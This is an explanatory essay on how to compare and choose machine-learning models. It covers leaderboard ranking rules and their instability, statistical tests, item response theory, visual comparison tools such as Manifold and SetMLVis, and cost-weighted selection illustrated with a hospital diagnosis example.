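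When there is no consistent order, one proposal is to look for a model that beats every other one. If none exists, the shortlist is the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from the OpenML collection, 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 gave a single winner. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the original list. A buyer who needs only one model can do without a full ranking in most of these cases.

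### Varied benchmarks are less stable

Zhang and Hardt measured how much rankings change in practice, which Arrow's theorem doesn't show. They studied eleven benchmarks that use win rates and seven that average scores.

For benchmarks that rank models by win rate, one study ranked the top fifth of the models on their own, then searched the other four fifths for the models whose addition would change this order the most. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one top model could move by at least half the length of the ranking.

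Adding models can't change an average score, so for the other seven benchmarks they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones. On average, this shrinks all the gaps between models on a task by the same proportion, which keeps their order on that task but gives the task less influence on the average score. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, they kept at least half of the correct answers on every task, and one of the 100 models still moved about 45 places.

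In both groups, the rankings tended to change more when the tasks disagreed more about which models were best. Zhang and Hardt measured the change in two ways, and its correlation with disagreement was 0.96 or 0.77 for the score averages and 0.61 or 0.50 for the win rates. These are the largest changes a search could find, so a typical new model would change the rankings less. Zhang and Hardt also had to fill in missing scores for some of the win-rate benchmarks, which makes the win-rate correlations less reliable.

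Stability alone is a poor goal. A benchmark made of 20 copies of one task would be perfectly stable, but 19 of them would add no information.

### Rules in current use

Some recent comparisons report more than one rule. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, ranked 16 models on eight benchmarks by both mean rank and mean accuracy. The company that built EngGPT2 sponsored the work. The two rules agree on nearly everything but put one pair in opposite orders:

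| | Mean rank | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 5.0 | 71% |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 5.1 | 73% |

Ministral has the higher accuracy on six of the eight benchmarks, by two to six points. Gemma leads by 7 points on a mathematics test and by 29 on a programming test, which gives it the higher mean accuracy. The 29-point lead matters only to buyers who will use the model for programming. Sassella and colleagues warn that the order of the models depends heavily on which datasets they chose.

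The tasks in CALAMITA, a collection of tests for Italian, are harder to combine because they use different metrics. A translation score and an accuracy don't share a scale, so their average means little. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025) therefore report both plain averages and scores rescaled between the worst and best of the four models they tested. They calculate these separately for abilities such as reasoning and translation, and decline to name an overall winner.

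The rescaled scores can depend heavily on which models are compared. In CALAMITA's fact-checking test, three models were right on 59.2%, 59.3% and 59.4% of the claims, and a fourth, ANITA, on 40.8%. After rescaling, the first three all score at least 0.98 and ANITA scores 0. Without ANITA, they would score 0, 0.5 and 1, although only 0.2 percentage points separate them. The model with 59.2% had labeled all but one of the 2,021 claims as true.

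A safer way to rescale accuracy uses the score expected from guessing:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Rescaling accuracy so that random guessing scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100% turns an accuracy of 70% into 60% on a test with four options and 40% on a test with two. Adding another model to the comparison doesn't change either figure. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) includes this rescaling among the options it compares, with negative values set to zero.

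They also show how much such choices can matter together by ranking six small Norwegian language models under two reasonable setups, which put 12 of the 15 pairs in opposite orders. The setups differed in how they rescaled scores and whether they averaged over tasks or over categories of task. They also differed in question format and metric, so the rules for combining tasks may explain only part of the reversal.

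Averaging over categories instead of tasks is a choice of weights. BabyLM, a contest for language models trained on little text, gives nine metrics equal weight. Seven measure language skills, and two measure how closely a model's behavior resembles human reading and word learning. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compare their own leading entry with eight from other teams. One of those, BabySteps, has the best average for language skills, at 53.6, but its overall score is 40.9, behind the leader's 42.3, because it averages −3.7 on the two human-similarity metrics. BabySteps would come first if those two metrics had less than about 5% of the total weight instead of 22%.

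### Tests that depend on the other models

Researchers who compare algorithms on many datasets often test whether two mean ranks differ by more than chance. The mean-ranks test, a common choice, uses

*z* = difference between the two mean ranks / √(*m*(*m* + 1) / 6*n*)

where *m* is again the number of algorithms and *n* the number of datasets. Both parts of the formula depend on the other algorithms. They affect the mean ranks, and their number affects the denominator.

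*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example in which two algorithms each win on 10 of 20 datasets, always by 30 points. Testing these two alone gives a p-value of 1, so there is no evidence of a difference. Adding three more algorithms to the comparison moves the mean ranks of the first two 1.5 places apart, which exceeds the 1.4 needed for the test to find a significant difference between them.

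Adding algorithms to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. In a simulation with a real difference between two algorithms, an ordinary paired test detected it 94% of the time. After three much stronger algorithms were added, the mean-ranks test detected it less than 5% of the time. The added algorithms beat the original two on practically every dataset, so the gap between the original two's mean ranks stayed the same while the denominator of the test statistic grew.

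Benavoli and colleagues also compared seven real classifiers on 54 datasets. Two of these were naive Bayes, a simple method based on probabilities, and a variant called hidden naive Bayes. When these two were compared alongside two of the other five classifiers, the test found a significant difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes in seven of the ten possible combinations.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two algorithms being compared. The sign test counts the datasets each one wins, much as McNemar's test counts discordant items. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes the size of each difference into account. It is usually more likely to detect a real difference, but it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their median. Its p-value for naive Bayes against hidden naive Bayes is 0.0002, regardless of which other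 algorithms are in the pool. Benavoli and colleagues still correct for the number of pairs tested.

X and Y split the five tasks three to two, which gives a sign test p-value of 1. Five tasks are too few for this test to show that either model is better in general, even if one wins all five.

### How much a model's rank varies between tasks

A mean rank of 10 could belong to a model that always comes tenth, or to one that alternates between first and nineteenth. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, propose giving each model a range of ranks to show the difference. Their method works as follows, with rank 1 as the best:

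1. On each task, compare every pair of models with a paired test, and correct for the number of comparisons.
2. Find each model's best plausible rank on the task, which is 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst plausible rank is *m* minus the number that are significantly worse.
3. Sort the model's best plausible ranks from all tasks and discard the lowest ones. Then sort its worst plausible ranks and discard the highest. The interval runs from the lowest remaining best rank to the highest remaining worst rank.

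The result predicts where the model will rank on a new task, provided the new task comes from the same source as the old ones.

Neuhof and Benjamini computed rank intervals for TabArena, which compares 44 models on 51 spreadsheet-style datasets. TabArena orders its models by Elo, a rating system from chess, and places one version of a simple method called KNN above five other models. The rank intervals show that every version of KNN was consistently among the worst, so a buyer shouldn't expect that version to do any better on new data.

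Two of the top models, RealMLP and CAT, have identical intervals but behave differently. CAT's plausible ranks cover a wide range on most datasets, so the tests often couldn't distinguish it from its rivals. RealMLP's range is narrow on some datasets and wide on others. Neuhof and Benjamini note that its ranges are narrower on tasks where the model predicts a number, and conclude that it would probably beat CAT on a new task of this kind. Narrow ranges alone don't support that conclusion, because a consistently mediocre model can also have them. It also depends on how high the ranks are.

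Neuhof and Benjamini discarded roughly a quarter of the values at each end in step 3, so each interval is guaranteed to have at least a 45% chance of containing the model's true rank on a new task, compared with the usual 95%. Discarding fewer values would raise that guarantee but widen the intervals. Because the intervals describe ranks, they apply only to this pool of 44 models.

### Estimating ability instead of averaging

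Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, avoids the choice between averages. It assumes that each model has an ability and each item a difficulty, and estimates both from the item-level results. The two-parameter version uses this formula:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The second item parameter, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. It is a form of the discrimination measure that test makers use to find faulty questions.

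| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success if *a* = 1 | Chance of success if *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |

Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the scale has no natural zero. A model with an ability of 2 is not twice as able as one with an ability of 1.

The main advantage is that models don't need to have answered the same questions. If one developer tests its model mostly on easy questions and another mostly on hard ones, the formula can still put both models on one scale, as long as enough other models have answered questions from both tests.

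Item response theory also has its own answer to how much an item is worth. Once the item parameters are known, a model's estimated ability depends on its answers only through

weighted score = sum over items of (*a* × score on the item)

An item therefore counts for more if models that succeed on it also tend to succeed on the rest. This helps reduce noise, but it ignores the consequences of getting an item wrong. If only a few questions test whether a model notices a dangerous drug dose, and results on them aren't closely related to general ability, those questions will get little weight.

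The model pool matters less here than for mean rank. If the item parameters stay fixed, adding Z can't change the abilities of X and Y. In practice, evaluators estimate these parameters from the pool, so a new model shifts them somewhat. Estimating the parameters also requires results from many models.

### When one ability is too few

As long as *a* is positive, the formula gives the abler of two models the better chance on every item. It can't describe X and Y, each of which is clearly better on some tasks. The EngGPT2 comparison contains a real case:

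| | Mean rank | Competition mathematics | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 8.0 | 49% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 0% | 92% |

A single ability would probably place these models close together and predict similar results for them on both tests. Evaluators can give each model two abilities instead:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *d*)))

Each item now has a weight for each ability, and *d* sets how hard the item is overall. Adding abilities always improves the fit to the answers used for estimation, so evaluators should check whether it also improves predictions of held-out answers. Two abilities no longer give a single ranking unless one model leads on both.

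The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, gives each model a single capability score. It builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which applies the one-ability formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items, giving each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The scores let readers compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. This is useful for tracking progress over the years, but less useful for choosing between EngGPT2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

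*General scales unlock AI evaluation* (2025) describes each model by a profile rather than a single rank. A language model rates each question's demands on 18 scales, which cover various kinds of reasoning and knowledge. The researchers then estimate the level of demand each model can handle on each scale. The study covered 15 language models and 63 tasks.

They also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. These predictions were better than those of programs that worked directly from the question's text, especially for tasks and benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data. This is a stricter test than fitting past scores, and it is directly relevant to a buyer.

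But the profiles depend on a language model's ratings of what each question demands, and a wrong rating distorts the profile of every model tested on that question. The profiles also don't show which model is best overall when each leads on some of the 18 numbers. To use the profiles, a buyer has to rate a sample of the cases the model will handle and see which of the 18 demands are high.

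## How people judge models from summary scores, and the displays built to help them

Accuracy, F1 and the confusion matrix all leave out information, but that doesn't prove that they mislead readers. In their paper on Manifold, a program for comparing models visually, Zhang and colleagues wrote that such summaries "can potentially lead to a biased cognition". They made this remark while reviewing earlier tools and gave no experiment or citation to support it.

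The remark could refer to either of two problems. The first is a lack of information. A hospital that has only the matrices of A and B can't work out that B is right on 70 of A's 100 errors. The second is that people can misjudge the information they have, for instance because a tall bar catches their eye. Item-level results fix the first problem but not necessarily the second, and they give people more to misread.

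A direct test would randomly show some people only the matrices and others the item-level results as well, then ask how many of A's errors B avoids. People who see only the matrices should say they can't tell. If many of them confidently called the models interchangeable, that would be evidence of bias. The studies that follow test for this bias less directly.

### When new measures change people's minds

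In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 people with some background in AI to choose a model to flag toxic comments on an imaginary social network. They had three options: one model trained in the standard way, one trained to give the same verdict when a word such as "gay" or "white" changes (the "consistent" model below), and one trained to be similarly accurate on comments about different groups (the "group" model). Participants chose four times, with new information before each choice.

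| Information shown before the choice | Standard | Consistent | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of accuracy, and confusion matrices | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Results for comments that mention certain groups | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Four sentences with the identity words swapped | 29% | 67% | 4% |
| Ten further checks chosen by the participant | 38% | 46% | 17% |

The 21 people who first chose the standard model had good reasons. It had the highest balanced accuracy, 89.6% against 88.3% for each of the others, and most of them wanted above all to catch toxic comments. But when the researchers swapped identity words, its classification stayed the same for only 50% of comments, compared with 74% for the consistent model and 72% for the group model. A confusion matrix doesn't show this, so it was reasonable to switch after learning about it.

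The choices between the two fairer models are harder to defend. Ashktorab and colleagues computed three measures over the whole dataset, and the two models were nearly identical on all of them. Even so, participants preferred the group model by 12 to 2 after seeing results for a few groups, and the consistent model by 16 to 1 after seeing four sentences. The first page had shown them that the two models were about equally accurate overall, but no page showed the overall fairness results, which were also close. Individual examples can therefore mislead people too, especially when there are only four.

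Some of the disagreement was about values. Ten people still chose the standard model after seeing the results for different groups, because it caught the most toxic comments. In one group of comments, it cleared only 59.5% of the harmless ones, which someone could accept if they considered a missed toxic comment far worse than a false alarm.

Everyone in the study saw the displays in the same order, so the effect of each one can't be isolated. Each page also emphasized one kind of fairness, which may have hinted at what the researchers wanted. They write that a view "can highly influence decision-makers", but concede elsewhere that they didn't investigate this effect.

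### The same numbers as text and as charts

Researchers can better test people's judgment by showing them the same numbers in different formats. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues had 1,326 people choose repeatedly between two investment programs. One paid men and women the same return, while the other had a higher average return but favored one gender. For example, the fair program might return 50% to everyone, and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women. Some participants read the returns as text and others saw them as bar charts.

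People chose the fair program 49.8% of the time when shown text and 34.8% of the time when shown charts. The researchers suggest that written numbers make it easy to work out the gap between men and women, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar.

The difference didn't reappear in their second experiment, which had 410 participants, eight wordings and four chart styles. People chose the fair program 41.0% of the time with text and 42.7% with charts. Gaba and colleagues report this small reversal as statistically significant, but they analyzed 9,600 percentages, all resampled from the same 410 people, as if they were separate observations. With only about 205 people per group, a gap this small could easily be chance. They argue that the two experiments don't conflict, because the second used only two sizes of bias from the wider range in the first. If so, the effect of a chart depends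 heavily on the numbers in it.

A third experiment, with 209 people, found a clearer effect. Some of the bar charts carried the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender".

| Warning | Chose the fair program |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| On the biased program | 54.2% |
| On the fair program | 25.4% |

In the last row, the warning was false and the chart showed equal returns for men and women, but many people still avoided the fair program. A few may have assumed the warning referred to something outside the chart. A "state of the art" label on a leaderboard might influence buyers in a similar way, but the experiment didn't test this.

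These experiments show that presentation can change a choice, but not that charts lead to worse choices, because whether equal returns are worth a lower average depends on a person's values. Participants also earned the same pay whatever they chose, and none saw a confusion matrix.

### When the summaries disagree

People may also weigh the same summaries differently. In *Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection*, Chen and Cummings (2023) asked 33 people with machine-learning experience to choose among hidden Markov models. These models describe a sequence of actions, here moves in a computer game, as the result of the player switching between several hidden states. Adding states makes a model fit the data more closely, but also makes it harder to interpret and more likely to fit noise.

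For each of three datasets, participants saw which model each of seven standard formulas ranked best. The models were also tested on held-out parts of the data, and participants saw which did best on average, which was most consistent and which had the best worst case. On one dataset, the same model was the most consistent and had the best worst case, and 31 of the 33 participants chose it. On the other two, a different model led on each of these three measures, and participants disagreed about which to choose. For the smallest dataset, thirteen people chose the simplest possible model, which had two states, while others rejected it as too simple.

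Chen and Cummings also classed nearly 40% of participants as inconsistent because the factors they rated most important changed between datasets. This figure deserves some caution because a clustering algorithm set the cutoff, and changing one rating by a single point could turn a tie into a preference. The datasets also ranged in size from 30 to 2,980 recorded games, which is a sensible reason to change priorities.

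Ten participants said they wanted to know more about the context, such as what the model was for. *More than Marketing?* (2024), which draws on interviews with practitioners, reports a similar problem with benchmarks. A score of 80 is better than 70, but most benchmarks offer limited help with deployment decisions because they weren't designed for that. The paper adds that even an ideal benchmark wouldn't remove the need for human evaluation. Even a buyer with perfect judgment would struggle to decide from the scores alone, because they leave out necessary information.

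### How Manifold compares two models

Manifold supplies much of the missing information. It needs each model's answers and probabilities and the properties of the test items, but not access to the models' internals. It draws a separate plot for each pair of models and each class, with each item as a point.

Take models A and B and the class "positive". A point lies to the right of the center if A labels the item positive, and to the left if it doesn't. It lies above the center if B labels the item positive, and below if it doesn't. Its distance from the center along each axis is the probability that the model gives to the positive class. Blue points are truly positive and red points are truly negative. If 10 of the 30 errors that A and B share are misses and 20 are false alarms, the plot contains these points:

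| Quadrant | Labeled positive by | Blue points | Red points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | Both models | 70, both right | 20, both wrong |
| Upper left | B only | 10, only B right | 60, only A right |
| Lower right | A only | 10, only A right | 60, only B right |
| Lower left | Neither model | 10, both wrong | 760, both right |

The 140 disagreements are in the upper left and lower right, and the colors show which model is correct. A red point far to the right is a healthy patient whom A confidently flags as ill.

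The user then draws a line around a suspicious group of points, which Zhang and colleagues call a symptom set. A second view compares the properties of these items with those of each class. For text, the properties might be how often each word or phrase occurs. Manifold sorts them by how much they differ, and summarizes the overall difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = sum over properties of (share in the selected items × log(share in the selected items / share in the class))

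This is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

Each pair of models needs one plot per class, so the number of plots grows quickly as models are added. Twelve models form 66 pairs, which require 198 plots for three classes, though comparing one model with the other eleven takes only 33. The researchers also tried putting several models into a single confusion matrix, but users found it had too many values to compare.

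For larger comparisons, they propose a score that runs from −1 to 1:

complementarity = (items in the two disagreement quadrants − items in the two agreement quadrants) / all items

A and B score (140 − 860) / 1,000, or −0.72. A model that guessed by coin toss would disagree with A on about half the items and score around 0, so it would look like a much better partner for A than B does. Counting the errors that each model would correct in the other is safer, because the score does not depend on which model is right.

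### Twelve classifiers and the word "old"

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated Manifold with twelve classifiers that identify the author of a passage as Edgar Allan Poe, Mary Shelley or H. P. Lovecraft. A data scientist first ranked them by log loss, which punishes a model for giving the true author a low probability:

log loss = −average of ln(probability given to the true author)

Lower scores are better, and a model that gave each author a probability of one third would score 1.10. One of the twelve models did worse, with 1.17. The two best were a neural network that processes the words in order, with 0.479, and naive Bayes, which uses word counts, with 0.489. They typically gave the true author probabilities of about 62% and 61%, respectively, so by this measure the two are almost equal.

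In the plots, naive Bayes did better than three weaker models on most passages, so combining it with any of them promised little. Naive Bayes and the neural network each did better than the other on a similar number of passages, and the data scientist concluded that these two might work well together. This fits with how differently they work, but the paper doesn't report how many passages only one of them got right, or how well a combination scored.

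The data scientist then selected passages that naive Bayes got right but the neural network confidently attributed to Lovecraft. Most were by Poe, and the most frequent word in them was "old", which Lovecraft also used often. One idea was therefore to remove the word or reduce its weight. The explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues warn that such explanations may not be causal and need testing, and they report no test of this one. A simple test would be to replace "old" in those passages and see whether the network's answer changes.

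They infer that the selected passages most resemble Poe's because their chart of KL divergence has its largest area for Poe. A larger divergence normally means less similarity, so unless the chart inverts the measure, they read it backwards.

In another demonstration, about predicting demand for rental bikes, a user did act on the findings. The user selected cases where two models both predicted too high or both too low, and built new inputs from the differences between these cases. The error fell from 0.357 to 0.341. But the improved version also combined models, which can reduce error on its own, so it isn't clear how much the exploration contributed.

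Manifold got favorable feedback from ten practitioners at the ride-sharing company where the researchers developed it. The negative half of each axis confused two of them at first, because a probability can't be negative. The researchers didn't run a controlled comparison with another tool.

### Squares and Boxer

Squares, an earlier tool by Ren and colleagues, draws each test item as a small square. According to *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (2023), items that belong to a class but that the model assigned elsewhere are on the left of an axis. Items that the model assigned to the class are on the right, solid if correct and striped if wrong. The color of each error shows which other class was involved. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (2017) adds that users can see how the model's probabilities are distributed, at several levels of detail.

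*Track Xplorer* (2018) notes that this can reveal differences between classifiers with similar overall performance. For instance, one model might assign high probabilities to its wrong answers, while another assigns lower ones. But each model has its own display, and Zhang and colleagues object that these displays don't show how two models behave on the same item. If A and B had similar probabilities overall, their displays could look the same despite the 140 disagreements.

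Boxer, a program by Gleicher and colleagues, displays bar charts and confusion matrices in which every bar and cell is clickable. Clicking on A's errors selects those 100 cases, and a second click selects B's errors. Boxer shows that the two selections share 30 cases and marks each selection in every other chart. In a chart of the two sites, the hospital would see that 40 of A's errors come from site 2 but only 5 of B's do. It could then select the 30 shared errors and examine them in the same way.

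One of their examples concerns a program that sorts old plays into genres. To learn which features of the language it relied on, the researchers changed one feature slightly in every play and ran the program again. Changing a feature called *PersonProperty* barely affected accuracy, because the gains and losses canceled out. Boxer showed that the program was now getting different plays right, including 20% of those it had got wrong before. The feature therefore mattered, though such a small change in accuracy would normally suggest that it didn't.

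In another example, three classifiers predicted whether defendants would reoffend. One beat the others on every overall metric and was about equally accurate for white and Black defendants. However, its errors tended to be wrong "no" predictions for white defendants and wrong "yes" predictions for Black defendants. It identified none of the Black women who reoffended. Gleicher and colleagues acknowledge that analysts could find these problems with their own scripts or a specialized tool. Boxer's advantage would be speed, but they didn't measure that in a user study.

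An ordinary confusion matrix works badly when one item can have several labels, as when a photo of a dog on a beach is labelled both "dog" and "beach". *MLMC* (2025) covers this case, comparing several classifiers by item and by label. It deliberately offers few metrics because some are redundant.

### SetMLVis and a study of eight students

SetMLVis, a program by Panavas and colleagues, uses sets to compare models that detect objects in images. It matches the models' detections with one another before checking them against the correct answers. A chart has a bar for each combination of models, such as "A and B but not C". Three models have 7 possible combinations and ten have 1,023, so comparing many models requires filters.

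They compared it with FiftyOne, a widely used open-source program that has no such chart. Eight graduate students did five tasks with both programs, using six images and the results of four models.

| Task | Correct with FiftyOne | Correct with SetMLVis |
|---|---|---|
| Find which two models share the most detections | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Find a car that two models detect and two miss | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
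| Find errors that only one model makes | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Find a pattern in one model's false alarms | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Find objects that all four models get wrong | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In nine cases a student succeeded with only one of the programs, and each time it was SetMLVis. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.004. But the nine results come from only eight students, so they aren't independent, and seven of them come from just two tasks. Two of the researchers judged whether the answers were correct. The team admits that it first miscalculated the number of participants needed as five, and that the corrected number was more than eight.

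The students also reported less mental effort with SetMLVis. The published test statistic, 1,279, is too large for the eight pairs of averages the paper describes, because the ranks of eight pairs add up to only 36. The researchers must have counted each student's several ratings separately, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The study is still useful because its tasks had right and wrong answers. One student using FiftyOne saw that two models had the same number of correct detections and asked, "how do I know that they are the same true positives?" The student understood what the summary left out and wasn't misled by it, so the problem, at least for this student, was missing information.

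However, SetMLVis introduced a new source of error. In the first task, students were supposed to count all the detections that two models shared, but they often counted only those that the other two models did not make. The researchers seem to make the same mistake. They write that two image classifiers with equal average precision "rarely make the same predictions", and point to a short bar that leaves out every prediction a third model also made. Elsewhere, they give the two classifiers a Jaccard similarity of 0.82 (the number of predictions both make divided by the number that either makes), which means the classifiers agreed on most images.

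Most students preferred the filters to the chart. They also found FiftyOne better for examining a single model. Those with experience in object detection wanted to see missed objects, which SetMLVis doesn't show.

### Comparing chatbots side by side

Set displays need a rule for when two answers agree. For classifiers, the labels must match. For object detectors, Panavas and colleagues count two boxes as the same detection if their overlap is at least 30% of the area they cover together. For house prices, they count predictions as agreeing if they are within $10,000 of each other. The display will show false disagreements if the rule is too strict and hide real ones if it is too loose.

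Agreement between chatbots is harder to judge, because two of them can give the same advice in different words. Exact matching would count this as a disagreement, and using another model to decide would add that model's errors.

When each answer has a score, evaluators can compare an old model with a new one question by question. They can run every question several times on both models and plot each question as a point, with the old model's success rate on the horizontal axis and the new model's on the vertical axis. Success rates haven't changed much for questions near the diagonal. For questions far from it, evaluators can read the two models' answers side by side. With ten runs per model, a rise from three successes to six could still be chance, so it makes sense to start with the largest changes.

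Reading answers side by side can also mislead, because people may reward answers a company doesn't want. Chatbot Arena users, for example, voted for models that complied with toxic requests. A company that wants a model to refuse such requests should write down what counts as a good answer before its staff compare responses, and should hide the models' names from them.

### Seeing patterns in noise

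People who explore results by eye will find patterns even when the differences are due to chance. Suppose the hospital has recorded 40 yes-or-no properties that have nothing to do with the errors, each true of half the patients. It compares the 70 cases that only A gets wrong with the 70 that only B gets wrong. By chance, about four of the 40 properties will differ by at least ten cases, such as 40 against 30. A doctor could probably think of a medical reason for any of these differences.

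Automated searches for weak slices have the same problem, but the evaluator knows how many slices the program tested and can correct for that number. Someone who glances at 198 plots and remembers one can't make this correction, because they don't know how many comparisons they made. Letting a program suggest groups doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues found early evidence that new inputs built from very fine clusters overfit the training data.

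The remedy is to look for patterns in one half of the cases, describe any pattern in words that someone else could apply, and test it once on the other half. The difference between the two sites would easily pass this test. In half of the data, A would make about 20 errors at site 2 and B two or three, a gap far larger than chance would explain. Half of the test set may have too few cases to confirm smaller patterns.

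An analyst can check whether an apparent difference between models A and B is only noise, without extra data, by hiding the real display among 19 others. To make each of the others, a program decides at random, for each item, whether to swap the two models' answers. If the difference is only noise, a colleague who hasn't seen the results has a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real display.

With these precautions, looking at cases is still worthwhile because people can notice things that nobody recorded. For example, they can notice that the X-rays in which a model missed a collapsed lung show no chest drain.

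## Choosing a model for a given use

To choose between A, B and C, the hospital needs its findings in one place. Suppose one patient in ten has the disease at each site, and the models' errors divide like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses at site 1 (80 positives) | 12 | 19 | 48 |
| False alarms at site 1 (720 negatives) | 48 | 76 | 24 |
| Misses at site 2 (20 positives) | 8 | 1 | 12 |
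| False alarms at site 2 (180 negatives) | 32 | 4 | 6 |

Each model has the fewest errors in at least one row, so the choice depends on facts about the hospital.

### Rules for choosing

One rule is to reject a model if another is at least as good on every measure that matters and better on at least one. This relation between the two models is called Pareto dominance. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare language models on accuracy and price.

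The rule doesn't eliminate any of the three models at first. It becomes useful once the doctors agree that a miss is, say, 10 times as bad as a false alarm, because the hospital can then combine both kinds of error into one measure of expected harm. The table gives this harm per 100 patients, with each miss counted as 10 false alarms.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 56 |
| B | 33 | 7 |
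| C | 63 | 63 |

B's errors do less harm than C's at both sites, so the hospital can reject C without knowing where its future patients will come from. The doctors don't have to agree that a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, since B beats C at both sites whenever a miss is more than about 1.8 times as bad.

If the hospital knows what share of its patients will come from each site, it can weight the sites by those shares to choose between the two remaining models, A and B. With 10% of patients from site 2, A's cost is 24.5 per 100 patients and B's is 30.6. With 50%, A's cost is 38.5 and B's is 20.1. The costs are equal when 20% of patients come from site 2, and B's is lower above that share.

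A weighted average lets good results at one site make up for bad ones at the other. With 10% of patients from site 2, A has the higher average even though it misses 40% of the positive cases at that site. A hospital that finds this unacceptable can set a minimum for each site before comparing averages. If it requires a recall of at least 70% at each site, only B passes, with 76% at site 1 and 95% at site 2.

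This evidence is fairly weak, though. The 95% interval for A's recall at site 2 runs from 39% to 78%, so A may meet the minimum there. B's interval at site 1 runs from 66% to 84%, so B may fall short of it there. A stricter hospital would require the lower end of the interval to reach 70%. For a model with an observed recall of 80%, that takes about 80 positive cases at each site, which means testing about 800 patients per site.

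If the hospital can't predict its mix, it can choose the model with the best result on its worst slice. On cost, that is B, with 33 against 56 for A and 63 for C. On accuracy, it would be C, which is right 91% of the time at both sites but misses 60% of the patients who have the disease. The hospital should therefore apply this rule to the metric it has already chosen. It should also use what it knows about the mix. If site 2 will supply between 5% and 15% of patients, A has the lower cost throughout that range, and the rule would wrongly select B.

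| What the hospital knows | Choice |
|---|---|
| A miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and 10% of patients come from site 2 | A |
| A miss is 10 times as bad, and 50% of patients come from site 2 | B |
| A miss is 10 times as bad, and the mix is unknown | B |
| Recall must be at least 70% at both sites | B |
| A miss is no worse than a false alarm, and the mix is the same as in the test | C |

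### When models nearly tie

If site 2 supplies 20% of the patients, A and B tie on cost, but the choice between them still changes the diagnosis of 140 patients in every 1,000. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, named this problem predictive multiplicity: models that perform almost equally well can give the same person conflicting predictions. They measure it in two ways, starting from the most accurate model and all models within a chosen tolerance of it:

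- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one of these models would change the prediction.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching to any one of these models.

They also prove a limit:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × error rate of the best model + tolerance

A and B both have error rates of 10%, so the limit is 20%, and their 14% is well within it.

Marx and colleagues examined data on whether US defendants were arrested again. Among simple linear models within one percentage point of the best, they found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. These are worst cases, because they built the models to contradict the best one. When they only varied a setting of an ordinary training method, discrepancy was 7% and ambiguity was 10%. The best model was also wrong about a third of the time, which left a lot of room for disagreement.

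More recent results vary widely. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 models to predict which people leaving Catalan prisons would return. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people on average. All the models agreed for about 70% of people, and most of the conflicts involved people close to the threshold. They suggest that agreement was high partly because they required every model to have similar error rates across groups and to lower a person's risk score for progress in rehabilitation. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which most disagreement was also near the threshold and fell disproportionately on minority groups.

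In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four network designs on each of five kinds of medical image. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Copies of one design disagreed on 1.2% of blood cell images, while copies of another disagreed on 50% of breast ultrasounds. Where a larger network was clearly more accurate, its copies also disagreed less, so improving accuracy can reduce disagreement.

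Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that test scores can't identify a best copy, because their main analysis could distinguish only two of the 1,000 copies from the best of their group. But that analysis checks whether separate confidence intervals overlap, which misses many real differences. They also ran McNemar's test, and for one design on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other copies were indistinguishable from the best. That figure is probably too low because the best copy was partly lucky, but true ties still seem less common than the main analysis suggests.

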